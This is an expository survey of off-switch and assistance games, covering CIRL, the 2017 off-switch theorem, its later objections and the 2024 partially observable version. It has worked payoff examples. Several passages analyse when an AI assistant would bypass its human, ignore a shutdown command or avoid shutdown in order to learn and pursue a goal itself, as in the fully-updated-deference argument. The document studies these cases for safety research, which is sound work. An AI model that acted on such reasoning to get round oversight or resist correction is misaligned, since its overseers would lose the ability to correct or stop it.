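# Off-switch games and assistance games since 2024

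## The off-switch game and assistance games before 2024

An assistance game is a mathematical model of two players, a human and an AI assistant, who share a goal that only the human knows at the start. The assistant gets the same score as the human, so it does well only by learning what the human wants and helping to achieve it. The off-switch game is a very small assistance game in which the assistant must take a single proposed action, switch itself off, or let the human decide. Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, released papers on both in 2016.

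Off-switch games and assistance games address an older worry about machines that pursue fixed objectives. Such a machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach its objective once it is off. This is true even without a survival instinct, as in Russell's example of a robot whose only job is to fetch the coffee. Fixed objectives are also easy to get wrong. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. The Berkeley proposal was for the machine to start out uncertain about its objective and learn it from the person it serves. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and much of the argument about assistance games concerns whether uncertainty about the objective is enough to make a system corrigible.

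### The general game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formal definition, and for some years the game went by the initials of that title, CIRL. It has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world, which both players see;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the two actions;
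- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the true one;
- a single reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players;
- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of the first state and θ, and only the human sees θ. On each turn, both players observe the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see each other's action. An optimal policy pair is a human strategy and an assistant strategy that together earn the highest expected reward. Teaching and learning follow from the shared reward rather than from any instruction in the definition, since a human who makes her goal clear gets better help.

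The older method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a reward function by watching a person act, then optimises it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in this. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's aim to maximise the person's reward, whatever it turns out to be. The second, more fundamental fault is that IRL treats the person as an expert who does the task efficiently, as if no robot were there, and an efficient demonstration is often a poor way to teach the robot.

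In their office-supplies example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she acts as if alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51. IRL is the robot's best response (the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other player) to a human who acts as if alone, but the two can do better with a different pair of strategies.

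Some evidence suggests that people teach this way without being asked. Malik and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had participants do a small recipe task with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot. Participants did better with the CIRL robot and generally preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both, so the advantage probably came from how much the CIRL robot inferred from their choices.

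*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2020, extended the comparison to reward learning in general. A reward learner settles on a reward function and then acts on it. In an assistance game, a single policy both learns and acts, so the assistant can start on the parts of a task that every plausible goal requires, delay a question until the answer matters, and choose actions partly for the information they will provide. These advantages concern the assistant's usefulness, while the off-switch game was meant to supply the argument about control.

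### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, which appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2017, cut the general game down to a single decision. The assistant is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U;
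- wait, which means announcing the action and letting the human either allow it, for U, or press the off switch, for 0;
- switch itself off, for 0.

A rational human allows the action when its value, U, is zero or more and presses the off switch when U is negative. Suppose the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and probability 0.4 to U being −8.

| Assistant's move | Action worth +10 (probability 0.6) | Action worth −8 (probability 0.4) | Expected payoff |
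|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats acting by 3.2 because there is a 0.4 chance that the human prevents a loss of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, when the human is rational, the gain from waiting over the assistant's next best option is the smaller of two quantities: the expected benefit of allowing good actions, here 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the expected loss avoided by blocking bad ones, here 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Neither can be negative. Both are positive whenever the assistant gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, and waiting is then strictly best. As in value-of-information reasoning, waiting helps because the assistant learns the sign of U from the human's choice before anything irreversible happens.

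The gain from waiting shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain of U. If the probability of +10 rises from 0.6 to 0.99, acting is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.90. At probability 1, both are worth 10 if the human is perfectly rational, so the assistant is indifferent between them. Any chance that she will wrongly press the switch makes acting better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that when the assistant is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational.

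The human's decision must also depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected payoff of waiting would be a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and from being off, which can never exceed the larger of the two. So the theorem needs an assistant that is unsure and a human whose veto carries information. It also requires that the human know everything relevant that the assistant knows, a condition that got little attention at the time and that researchers dropped only in 2024.

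### When the human makes mistakes

People do not always choose the better option, and the usual way to model this is the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better options more often but not always. The probability of each choice is proportional to the exponential of its value, so costly mistakes are rare and cheap ones common. In the off-switch game this gives

Pr(human allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

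Here a high β means a more error-prone human: β = 0 is perfect rationality, and as β grows without limit she comes to toss a coin. (Other papers use the same letter the other way round.)

In the example, this human with β = 4 allows the +10 action 92% of the time and the −8 action 12% of the time. Waiting for her decision is then worth about 5.2, still well above the 2.8 from acting without asking. With β = 20, she allows the two actions 62% and 40% of the time, and waiting is worth only about 2.5, so the assistant does better to act without asking. As β rises, acting becomes better than waiting just below β = 15. An assistant can also bypass a competent overseer simply because it is more confident than she is reliable. If β is still 4 but the assistant is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.1 and waiting about 8.7.

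For an assistant whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the gain from waiting exactly:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

In this formula, π′ is the rate at which the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The term after the minus sign is the value that would be lost if her vetoes came at random. The assistant does better to wait when its uncertainty, weighted by how closely her decisions track the truth, exceeds that loss. Otherwise it has no incentive to wait, which is sometimes desirable. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch.

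A designer could try to fix the problem by making the assistant very unsure of everything. In the paper's simulations, extra uncertainty made the assistant defer more but also made its help less useful. The assistant produced the most value for its customer when its stated uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. The loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions the assistant had to choose among, so this fix looks less promising for a capable general assistant.

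### Objections from 2017 to 2022

All of this assumes that the assistant's uncertainty is of the right kind. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens when a programmer has made an error. In his example, the goal θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human (2 or −50), and a safe action is worth 1. In one system out of ten, a sign error has turned the risky payoff into 2 + 52θ. The faulty system computes that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is. It may be unsure about θ, but nothing the human could tell it about θ would change its choice, so it ignores both her and the shutdown command. There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and θ = 1, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5 and leaves it negative whatever the human does.

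The off-switch theorem does not cover this case because it requires the assistant's beliefs about the goal to be correct. Carey tried several repairs. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command works in the simple game and raises the expected value to 0.9, but the faulty system avoids the states in which the button works when it has a way to do so. A large reward for shutting down makes systems without the fault shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the system would have received by continuing, even a trivial penalty or gain from avoiding the button determines the outcome.

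Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley had proposed a test for bad models in which the assistant obeys for a trial period and then defers for good if its model fails to predict the human's orders. Carey's counterexample is a system whose model lumps a good action together with a bad one, so it cannot tell them apart. The system predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test, and goes on taking the bad action. He concluded that shutdown should rest on a small module that engineers can verify separately, though he thought it feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

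Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, kept the assistant's beliefs correct and changed the rules of the game instead. In a 100-round game with two possible actions, a (worth −1) and b (worth +1), the assistant proposes a and the human tells it to shut down. It would comply if the game had only one round, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing for the moment, and propose b next. A simple fix is to let the human reply "wait" as well as "shut down", so that a shutdown order means no available action is worth taking.

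Longer plans bring back the problem of human error, because people find a plan of many steps harder to judge than a single action, and the assistant has more reason to disregard an order that is more likely to be mistaken. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking only about small, simple steps. But questions take time and attention. In the worked example above, waiting gains 3.2, so the assistant will act without asking if a question lowers the human's payoff by more than 3.2. Over many rounds the best policy will usually skip some questions, and few people would want an assistant that never did. Freedman and Gleave give the example of a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug, which is corrigible but practically useless. They also noticed that the failures in their examples were mostly mild. The assistants paused or fell back on cautious behaviour, and were unlikely to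 carry out the plan that the human had just rejected. This is somewhat reassuring, but it rests on a handful of toy cases, and Freedman and Gleave call for research on whether it holds more widely.

The problem of fully updated deference did more than any other objection to turn alignment researchers against the framework. It came from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its standard statement is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. An AI considers three candidate goals equally likely. It begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and infers that the first is wrong. It can now pursue a compromise between the other two, or shut down and leave the task to the humans, who know which goal is right. Suppose the compromise scores 40 under either goal, the humans working alone would reach 60, and the AI could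 reach 95 if it knew the true goal. Shutting down beats the compromise, but the AI would do better still by avoiding shutdown, observing the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal itself. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything further.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves warned that their result might not hold if the robot had sources of information about the goal other than the human's decision, the only source in their game. The robot might then disable its switch, learn what it needed and decide afterwards. Arbital points out that designing an AI to believe it cannot learn the goal from human behaviour would remove this problem but also the AI's reason to defer, which was that it took human behaviour to track the true goal. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI averages over it and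 behaves as though it had a fixed goal.

Defenders of assistance games reasonably replied that if the true human goal is among the candidates, an AI that has learned it and still avoids shutdown is doing what that goal recommends. Avoiding shutdown is a problem only if the candidates omit the true goal or the AI learns the wrong one, which is the misspecification problem Carey raised. In the discussion of his post with Freedman, Adam Gleave gives the example of an AI convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the AI may attribute the request to a bias against admitting to plain tastes. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a starker example, in which the AI intends to tile the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

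The reply identifies the difficulty correctly, and the critics could accept nearly all of it, but it does not restore the safety argument. Nobody knew how to write down a set of candidate goals and a model of human behaviour from which an AI would reliably learn the right values, and people want an off switch in case they get these wrong. Uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to defer only while it is still learning and asking the human is the best way to learn. In the same discussion, Shah said he had never counted shutdown among the advantages of assistance, since optimal policies under either approach would tend to avoid it.

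### Why few people trained assistants this way

Assistance games also faced practical obstacles, which probably mattered more to people outside alignment research. An optimal policy pair is hard to compute. In general, solving games in which cooperating players each hold private information is NEXP-complete, and the known methods take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that CIRL is easier, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. They reduced it to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. This POMDP has one hidden state for each combination of world state and goal. But at every step the agent has to choose a rule that assigns a human action to each possible goal. With three human actions and ten goals, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules. The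 method of Malik and colleagues reduced the computation needed, but researchers still solved only small problems.

Lawrence Chan, who came to the Berkeley group as an intern in 2017, tried to model the human more realistically. People often do not know what they like until they have tried it, and durian is one of his examples. He explains in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that the robot then needed a probability distribution over the human's own probability distribution over rewards, and that the POMDP solvers of the day scaled very poorly to this problem. He instead trained a neural network in simulation, on a problem with a few actions and almost no environment. As far as he can tell, no one in AI safety built on the result.

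The human models were also weak because the same behaviour can reflect what a person wants, a bias she has, or some mixture, and observation alone cannot separate them. Researchers assumed Boltzmann rationality largely because they needed some model of how people choose. Another problem was that the list of possible goals in the worked cases was short and supplied by the designer. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed training the assistant to increase the person's control over her surroundings instead of inferring her goal, because they thought inference was too hard with many goals or no clear set of candidates.

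Meanwhile, a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had become the default by 2022, according to Chan. RLHF fits a reward model to people's judgements of a system's outputs and then trains the system to score well on it. It keeps the old split between learning a reward and optimising it, with no human acting alongside the system and no explicit account of how unsure people are about their own preferences. But it works on large language models, and nobody had shown that assistance games did. Some researchers also doubted that assistance games suited deep learning at all, because training searches for a network that performs well, and nothing guarantees that the resulting network will keep track of its own uncertainty about what people want. Chan, who worked on assistance games, thinks the framework was too hard to apply to large models and, as theory, not very fruitful.

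Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) introduced the first large-scale solver for assistance games in *AssistanceZero*. They attribute the neglect of these games to two of these difficulties, planning under uncertainty and modelling the human accurately. They still consider assistance games worth the effort because RLHF can reward an assistant for deceiving its user.

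## Unequal information and the failure of deference, November 2024

The off-switch theorem of 2017 holds only if the human has all the relevant information that the assistant has. This is an odd condition for the shutdown problem, because people worry about shutdown mainly with very capable systems, which would probably compute faster than their overseers, draw on more sensors and detect things they miss. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) removed the condition in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, released in November 2024 and published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025. Five of the six authors, including Russell, were at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. They proved that an assistant may do best to bypass the human some of the time, even when the two have exactly the same goals and the human reasons perfectly.

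Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had come close to the question in a footnote to the 2017 paper. They remarked that even a robot that knew the human's preferences exactly might need an off switch, because it could be missing a fact she knows and choose an action she knows would be disastrous. The argument for deferring to her still holds in that case, because she knows more than the robot, but it fails when the robot also knows something she does not.

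### The rules of the new game

The partially observable off-switch game, or PO-OSG, keeps the three moves of the original and changes what the players can see. It has these parts:

- a set S of possible states of the world, with a starting probability for each;
- a set of possible observations for the human and another for the assistant;
- a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of every pair of observations;
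- a shared payoff, which is u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not.

The two sets of observations and the rule together form the "observation structure". Chance first picks a state, and each player privately receives an observation. The assistant then moves, and if it waits, the human decides, as in the original game.

The state includes everything that affects the payoff, including the human's preferences, which she observes. The 2017 game is the special case in which she observes the exact value of the action and the assistant observes nothing. Garber and colleagues describe acting immediately as disabling the off switch and then acting. But in the model, an assistant that sabotages its switch is the same as one that acts without asking.

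Several assumptions carry over from 2017. The players share one payoff, and there is only one round. The human is rational, meaning she picks whichever option has the higher expected payoff given what she knows. Asking her doesn't lower the payoff, since an action is worth the same whether the assistant takes it unasked or after her approval. Both players also know the rules and the starting probabilities. Earlier critics had already shown that an assistant may bypass a human who makes mistakes, or one whose attention is taken up by being asked, if that lowers the payoff. Some of the assumptions will fail in practice, but they rule out both of these reasons, so any remaining failure to defer must come from the difference in what the players know.

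A strategy in this game is a rule that assigns a move to each observation a player might receive. Garber and colleagues study optimal pairs of strategies, and they can consider only deterministic ones because neither player gains by choosing moves at random.

### The File Deletion Game

In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files with the assistant's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. These are also equally likely, and only the assistant can tell which it has written. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or switch itself off. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

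| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Compatible code is worth more on version 2.0 because that version runs faster. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 machine, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails but does little damage.

If the assistant always waits, the human must decide whether to run the code without knowing which kind it is. On version 1.0, running it is worth +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth −1 or +5, which averages +2, so she agrees. Refusing is worth 0, so the expected payoff across the two versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

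Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. On versions 1.0 and 2.0 respectively, the payoffs are +3 and −1 for legacy code, and 0 and +5 for modern code. The four cases are equally likely, so the expected payoff is 7/4. Only the outcome for legacy code on a version 1.0 machine has changed. The code works there, but a human who could not see that it was legacy code would have refused it for fear of a crash.

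The assistant has nine possible strategies. The next table gives the expected payoff of each when the human responds as well as she can.

| | Modern code: act | Modern code: wait | Modern code: switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy code: act | 1/2 | **7/4** | 1/2 |
| Legacy code: wait | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Legacy code: switch off | 0 | 5/4 | 0 |

The assistant's only optimal strategy is therefore to run legacy code without asking and to wait when the code is modern. An assistant that always defers loses 3/4.

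For a given observation and human strategy, bypassing the human leads to a different result from waiting only when she would block the action. The assistant should therefore act if the action's average value in those cases, given what the assistant has seen, is above zero. She blocks code on version 1.0, where legacy code is worth +3 and modern code is worth −5, so the assistant should run legacy code but wait if the code is modern. In the 2017 game, a rational human blocks only harmful actions, so this average can never be positive.

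The result does not depend on the exact numbers. If running legacy code on version 2.0 had a payoff below −3, instead of −1, the assistant would do better to switch itself off on seeing legacy code than to run it. But always waiting would still not be optimal, because the answers that suit modern code (no on version 1.0, yes on version 2.0) are both wrong for legacy code. The human cannot give different answers for the two kinds of code unless she can tell them apart.

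Her refusal is the right decision given what she knows, whereas the human of the 2017 paper was prone to error. The assistant also knows too little to make every decision well. When it runs legacy code on a version 2.0 machine, she loses 1, and she would have stopped it if she had known what it was about to run. If they could pool their knowledge, they would run exactly the compatible code and earn 2.

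### When one player knows everything the other knows

Deference fails in this game because each player knows something useful that the other does not. The analysis is much simpler when only one of them does. Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observations redundant if they add no information about the state beyond what the human's observations provide. Formally, the assistant's observation is independent of the state conditional on the human's. It might be a copy of part of what she sees, or a noisy version of it. The human's observations are redundant if the same condition holds with the roles swapped.

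Their Proposition 4.3 has two halves:

- If the assistant's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits.
- If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never waits.

The proof is easiest to follow when the human can work out exactly what the assistant has seen. For any optimal policy pair, she then knows in each case whether the action would be taken, so the assistant can leave every decision to her and she can reproduce the pair's outcomes.

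Replacing the assistant's noisy version of the human's observation with a perfect copy cannot lower the best possible payoff. With a perfect copy, the assistant can always wait for the human's decision and still achieve that payoff. An assistant that always waits makes no use of its observation, so the same strategies earn just as much with the noisy version, and waiting is optimal there too. When the human's observations are redundant, the assistant can work out what she has seen and therefore what she would answer, so it can act without asking.

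The same reasoning applies to individual observations, even if the assistant knows what the human has seen only in some situations. It never needs to wait in those situations, and it can always wait when it can tell that she knows what it has seen.

Two changes to the File Deletion Game illustrate the proposition. If the human could read both the code and the version number, the assistant could always wait, and she would approve only compatible code, for a payoff of 2. If instead the assistant could read both, it would never need to ask. The payoff would again be 2, even though the human would have full control in the first case and none in the second.

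Proposition 4.3 generalises the 2017 theorem, which assumed that the human knew exactly what the action was worth to her. The proposition requires only that the assistant know nothing relevant that she doesn't. Suppose neither player knows whether a backup of the files exists. The human must then decide based on the average outcome, and she will sometimes approve a deletion that turns out to be disastrous. But the assistant can still leave every decision to her, because it has no information that would improve on her judgement.

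Proposition 4.3 is weaker than the older theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in one respect, because it guarantees only that always waiting is among the best strategies. The older theorem also gave a condition under which waiting is strictly better than anything else. If both players see exactly the same things, both halves of the proposition apply, so always waiting and never waiting earn the same payoff.

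The second half also gives reason to doubt that a well-meaning assistant will stay deferential as it learns. An assistant that knows everything the human knows, including her preferences, never needs to wait for her. The argument from fully updated deference leads to the same conclusion through different reasoning.

### What "more informative" means

In most real cases, each player knows things the other does not. Two obvious remedies are to tell the human more or to let the assistant see less. To find out whether either works, Garber and colleagues needed a precise way to compare observation structures.

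One structure is more informative than another if adding noise to what the players see in the first produces what they see in the second. For example, someone who sees that her system is version 1.1 is better informed than someone who sees only that it is version 1-point-something. Hiding the last digit of the full number produces the partial one, but the missing digit can't be recovered from the partial number.

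With two players, some kinds of "noise" pass information between them. Garber and colleagues give an example with two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. Acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. If each player sees one of the numbers, their best expected payoff is 3/4. If instead the human learns only whether the numbers differ and the assistant learns nothing, the assistant can always wait and the human can approve only when they differ, which raises the expected payoff to 1.

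Telling the human whether the two numbers differ gives her information about the assistant's number that she did not have before. Anyone who saw both numbers could work out whether they differ, so a definition could count that fact as a blurred version of the original observations. But such a definition would rank the version worth 3/4 as more informative than the version worth 1.

The definition they use, which comes from economics, rules this out. A garbling is any random rule that replaces a pair of observations with a new pair. It is independent if each player's new observation depends only on that player's old one. It is coordinated if it is a mixture of independent garblings. One can picture a die, unconnected with the state of the world, that picks one independent garbling from a list, which then blurs each player's observation separately. In symbols, a coordinated garbling ν has the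 form

ν(new pair | o_H, o_A) = Σᵢ qᵢ · νᵢᴴ(new o_H | o_H) · νᵢᴬ(new o_A | o_A),

where qᵢ is the probability that the die picks garbling i. The two players' noise may be correlated, because it depends on the same die, but neither player's new observation depends on what the other saw.

One observation structure is more informative than another if a coordinated garbling of the first reproduces the second's observation probabilities in every state. It is more informative *for the human* if the garbling changes only her observations, and more informative for the assistant if it changes only the assistant's.

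With this definition, more information never hurts the pair. Under Theorem 4.7, one observation structure is more informative than another exactly when the pair's best payoff under it is at least as high in every off-switch game of this kind, whatever the starting probabilities and payoffs. Garber and colleagues derived this from a theorem in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010), which gives the conditions under which one information structure is better than another for players with a common goal. David Blackwell had compared information sources for a single decision-maker in the early 1950s.

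Extra information cannot lower the best payoff, because the players could always blur their observations on purpose and play as before. They do not need the shared die to do this. If playing with it earns a certain average payoff, at least one face of the die earns that much or more, and they can agree on that face in advance. The theorem also includes the converse, that a structure which is not more informative than another does worse than it in some game.

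### Better information can mean less waiting

One might naturally expect deference to follow the same pattern as the payoff in Theorem 4.7. A human who knows everything the assistant knows can make every decision, so the assistant should presumably wait more as the human gets closer to knowing all of it. By the same reasoning, an assistant that knows less should wait more.

Garber and colleagues refuted both expectations with counterexamples. In Proposition 4.9, making the human strictly better informed makes the assistant wait strictly less often in optimal play. In Proposition 4.11, making the assistant strictly less informed has the same effect. "Strictly less often" means that the assistant stops waiting after some observations and does not start waiting after any others. Both propositions establish only that such games exist, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether they are common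 in the real world.

The counterexample for the human is a version of the File Deletion Game with three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code. As before, the assistant sees the type of code, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 2, she approves any code. If it is a 1, the four possible payoffs are +1, −5, −2 and +3, which average −3/4, so she refuses. The assistant does best to wait on both types of code. The code then runs only when the version is 2.0, which happens a third of the time. It is worth 3 in that case, so the expected payoff is 1.

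If the human can see the full version number, she refuses code on version 1.0, where it is worth −2 on average, and now approves it on version 1.1, where it is worth +1/2 on average. The payoff would rise to 7/6 if the assistant kept waiting for her decision on both types of code. It rises further, to 4/3, if the assistant runs type A code without asking and waits only on type B. This is the only optimal policy pair, so the assistant now bypasses the human half the time, even though she knows more than before.

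The test from the original game explains the change. When she saw only the first digit, she blocked type A code on versions 1.0 and 1.1, where it is worth +1 and −2. The average was negative, so her veto was useful and the assistant waited. Once she sees the full number, she begins to approve code on version 1.1, because type B code does well there. She now blocks type A code only on version 1.0, where it would have been worth +1, and allows it on version 1.1, where it is worth −2. Although the full number improves her decisions overall, she now makes the wrong decision about type A code on both older versions.

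Garber and colleagues explain this more generally by considering the set of states in which the action goes ahead. In each column of the payoff table, the code runs in every row if the assistant acts, in no row if it switches itself off, and in the rows the human approves if it waits. The human cannot see the column, so she has to approve the same rows in every column where the assistant waits. This limits the sets of states in which the pair can arrange for the code to run.

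When the human sees the full version number, she and the assistant can run the code in every state except the one where running it has a payoff of −5. The assistant acts on type A code and waits on type B code, and the human approves versions 1.1 and 2.0. This was impossible when she saw only the first digit, because she could not approve version 1.1 without also approving version 1.0. The best they could do then was to run the code only in the two states with version 2.0, which required the assistant to wait on both types.

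New information can therefore give the pair more sets to choose from without removing any old ones, so the payoff cannot fall. But the best of the new sets may call for either more waiting or less. In this game, as the human gets more information, the assistant alternates between waiting more and waiting less.

| What the human can see | Best payoff | When the assistant waits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version nor code | 1/2 | never needs to |
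| First digit of the version | 1 | on both types of code |
| Full version number | 4/3 | on type B only |
| Full version number and type of code | 5/3 | can do so on both types |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes that Proposition 4.3 covers. In the bottom row, the human knows everything the assistant knows, so full deference is optimal again, as in the 2017 result. But giving her only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less. This is a problem for designing oversight of a system that sees far more than its overseers, because designers will rarely be able to tell the overseers everything it sees.

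The counterexample for the assistant involves a bug-fixing tool. The human is equally likely to be a novice or an expert programmer, and she knows which she is. Her code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. The tool's action is to try to fix them all, which sometimes introduces new ones.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

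When the assistant can distinguish all three levels, it waits if there are few or some bugs and acts at once if there are many. When asked, a novice approves the fix and an expert refuses it. The fix then goes ahead whenever it helps and never when it does harm, so the expected payoff is 11/6.

A less observant assistant, which can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few, still waits when there are few. When there are more, the cases that an expert would block are worth −1 and +2. Their average is positive, so the assistant goes ahead without asking. With the sharper view, it could pick out the middle case and leave that decision to the human. The payoff falls to 5/3, and the probability that the assistant waits falls from 2/3 to 1/3. In this example, restricting the assistant's view of the code to make it more deferential would make it less useful and halve how often it asks.

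## Communication, unaware humans and the meaning of the result

Deference failed in the File Deletion Game because the human could not tell which kind of code the assistant had written. Garber and colleagues also studied what happens when the two players can send each other messages, so the assistant can tell her what it wrote. A complete report from the assistant makes full deference optimal again, but a partial report can make the assistant defer less than it would if it said nothing.

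### Waiting as a message

Even with no channel for messages, the human can learn something from whether the assistant waits for her approval. If she knows that it runs legacy code without asking, she can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication of one bit.

That bit can be valuable, as in their two-number game, where each player sees a 1 or a 2 and acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. In one optimal policy pair, the assistant acts at once when its number is 1 and asks the human when it is 2. A human who knows this approves if her own number is 1, because the numbers must then differ, and refuses if it is 2. The expected payoff is 3/4. If she learned nothing from being asked, she would expect acting to be worth 1/2 whichever number she saw, so she would approve every time and the expected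 payoff would fall to 1/2.

An assistant that always waited would also earn only 1/2, since a request that comes every time carries no information. It therefore has a reason to skip some requests so that the others are informative. This works only if both players agree on what a request means. An assistant that acts on 2 and waits on 1 does just as well with a human who knows that rule. If the assistant follows one rule and the human assumes the other, the expected payoff is 0, which is worse than if she had inferred nothing from the request.

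### A round of free messages

Letting the players communicate directly ought to remove this reason for skipping approval. Garber and colleagues added a round of messages to the PO-OSG, after the players receive their observations and before anyone acts. Each player has a fixed list of messages, and both send one at the same time. The messages have no direct effect on the payoff, which economists call "cheap talk". Neither player gains by lying, because they share a payoff, so the only limit on what they can convey is the number of messages on each list. A player with only one possible message can't convey anything, so the original game is the case in which both lists have length one.

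Theorem 5.4 of the full paper (5.5 in the shorter AAAI version) establishes that longer lists never lower the best achievable payoff. The players can always ignore the extra messages and play as before. The theorem leaves open who makes the decision, which is the subject of Corollary 5.6:

- If the assistant has at least as many messages as possible observations, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always waits.
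- If the human has at least as many messages as possible observations, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never waits.

Both halves follow from Proposition 4.3, because a player who has heard the other's whole observation knows everything the other knows. In the File Deletion Game, two messages are enough for a complete report, and the payoff rises from 7/4 to 2 whichever player reports. When both can report, leaving the human in charge does not raise the shared payoff, so a designer who wants that arrangement has to choose it for other reasons.

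Complete reports are also least practical in the cases that motivated the game. An assistant that has read a large codebase would need a different message for every codebase it might have read, and its overseer would have to absorb the message without time or effort, so in practice she would get a summary.

### How an extra message can reduce waiting

Proposition 5.7 shows that in some games, giving the assistant more messages makes it wait strictly less often. The full paper also contains the stronger claim that, for any starting number of messages, there is a game in which adding one more changes the assistant from always waiting to waiting with probability arbitrarily close to zero. The worked example covers the step from one message to two.

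In this example, the assistant sees A1, A2 or A3. A1 and A2 are rare, with probability p each. The human independently sees one of four equally likely signals. The payoffs are very large in the rare cases, so it is easiest to list each payoff already multiplied by the probability of what the assistant saw. The expected payoff is then the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

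| Human sees | A1 (probability p) | A2 (probability p) | A3 (probability 1 − 2p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| B4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

This table has +1.5 where the paper has +1, to break a tie. With +1, an assistant with two messages can do equally well by always waiting, so the example does not quite prove the proposition.

With one message, the assistant does best by always waiting. The human cannot distinguish the columns, so she approves only on B4, for a total of 30 and an expected payoff of 7.5. Acting immediately on A3 and waiting otherwise would give a total of 29.5.

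A second message lets the assistant tell her whether it has seen A1 or A2. She can then approve B1 and B4 in the first case and B2 and B4 in the second, for 15 in each case. If the assistant also waited on A3, it would have to reuse one of the two messages, and the best total would be 39. Acting on A3 without asking adds 9.5 to the 30, for a total of 39.5, so the assistant now waits only on A1 and A2. With a third message, it could identify A3 as well and would go back to always waiting, for a total of 41.5.

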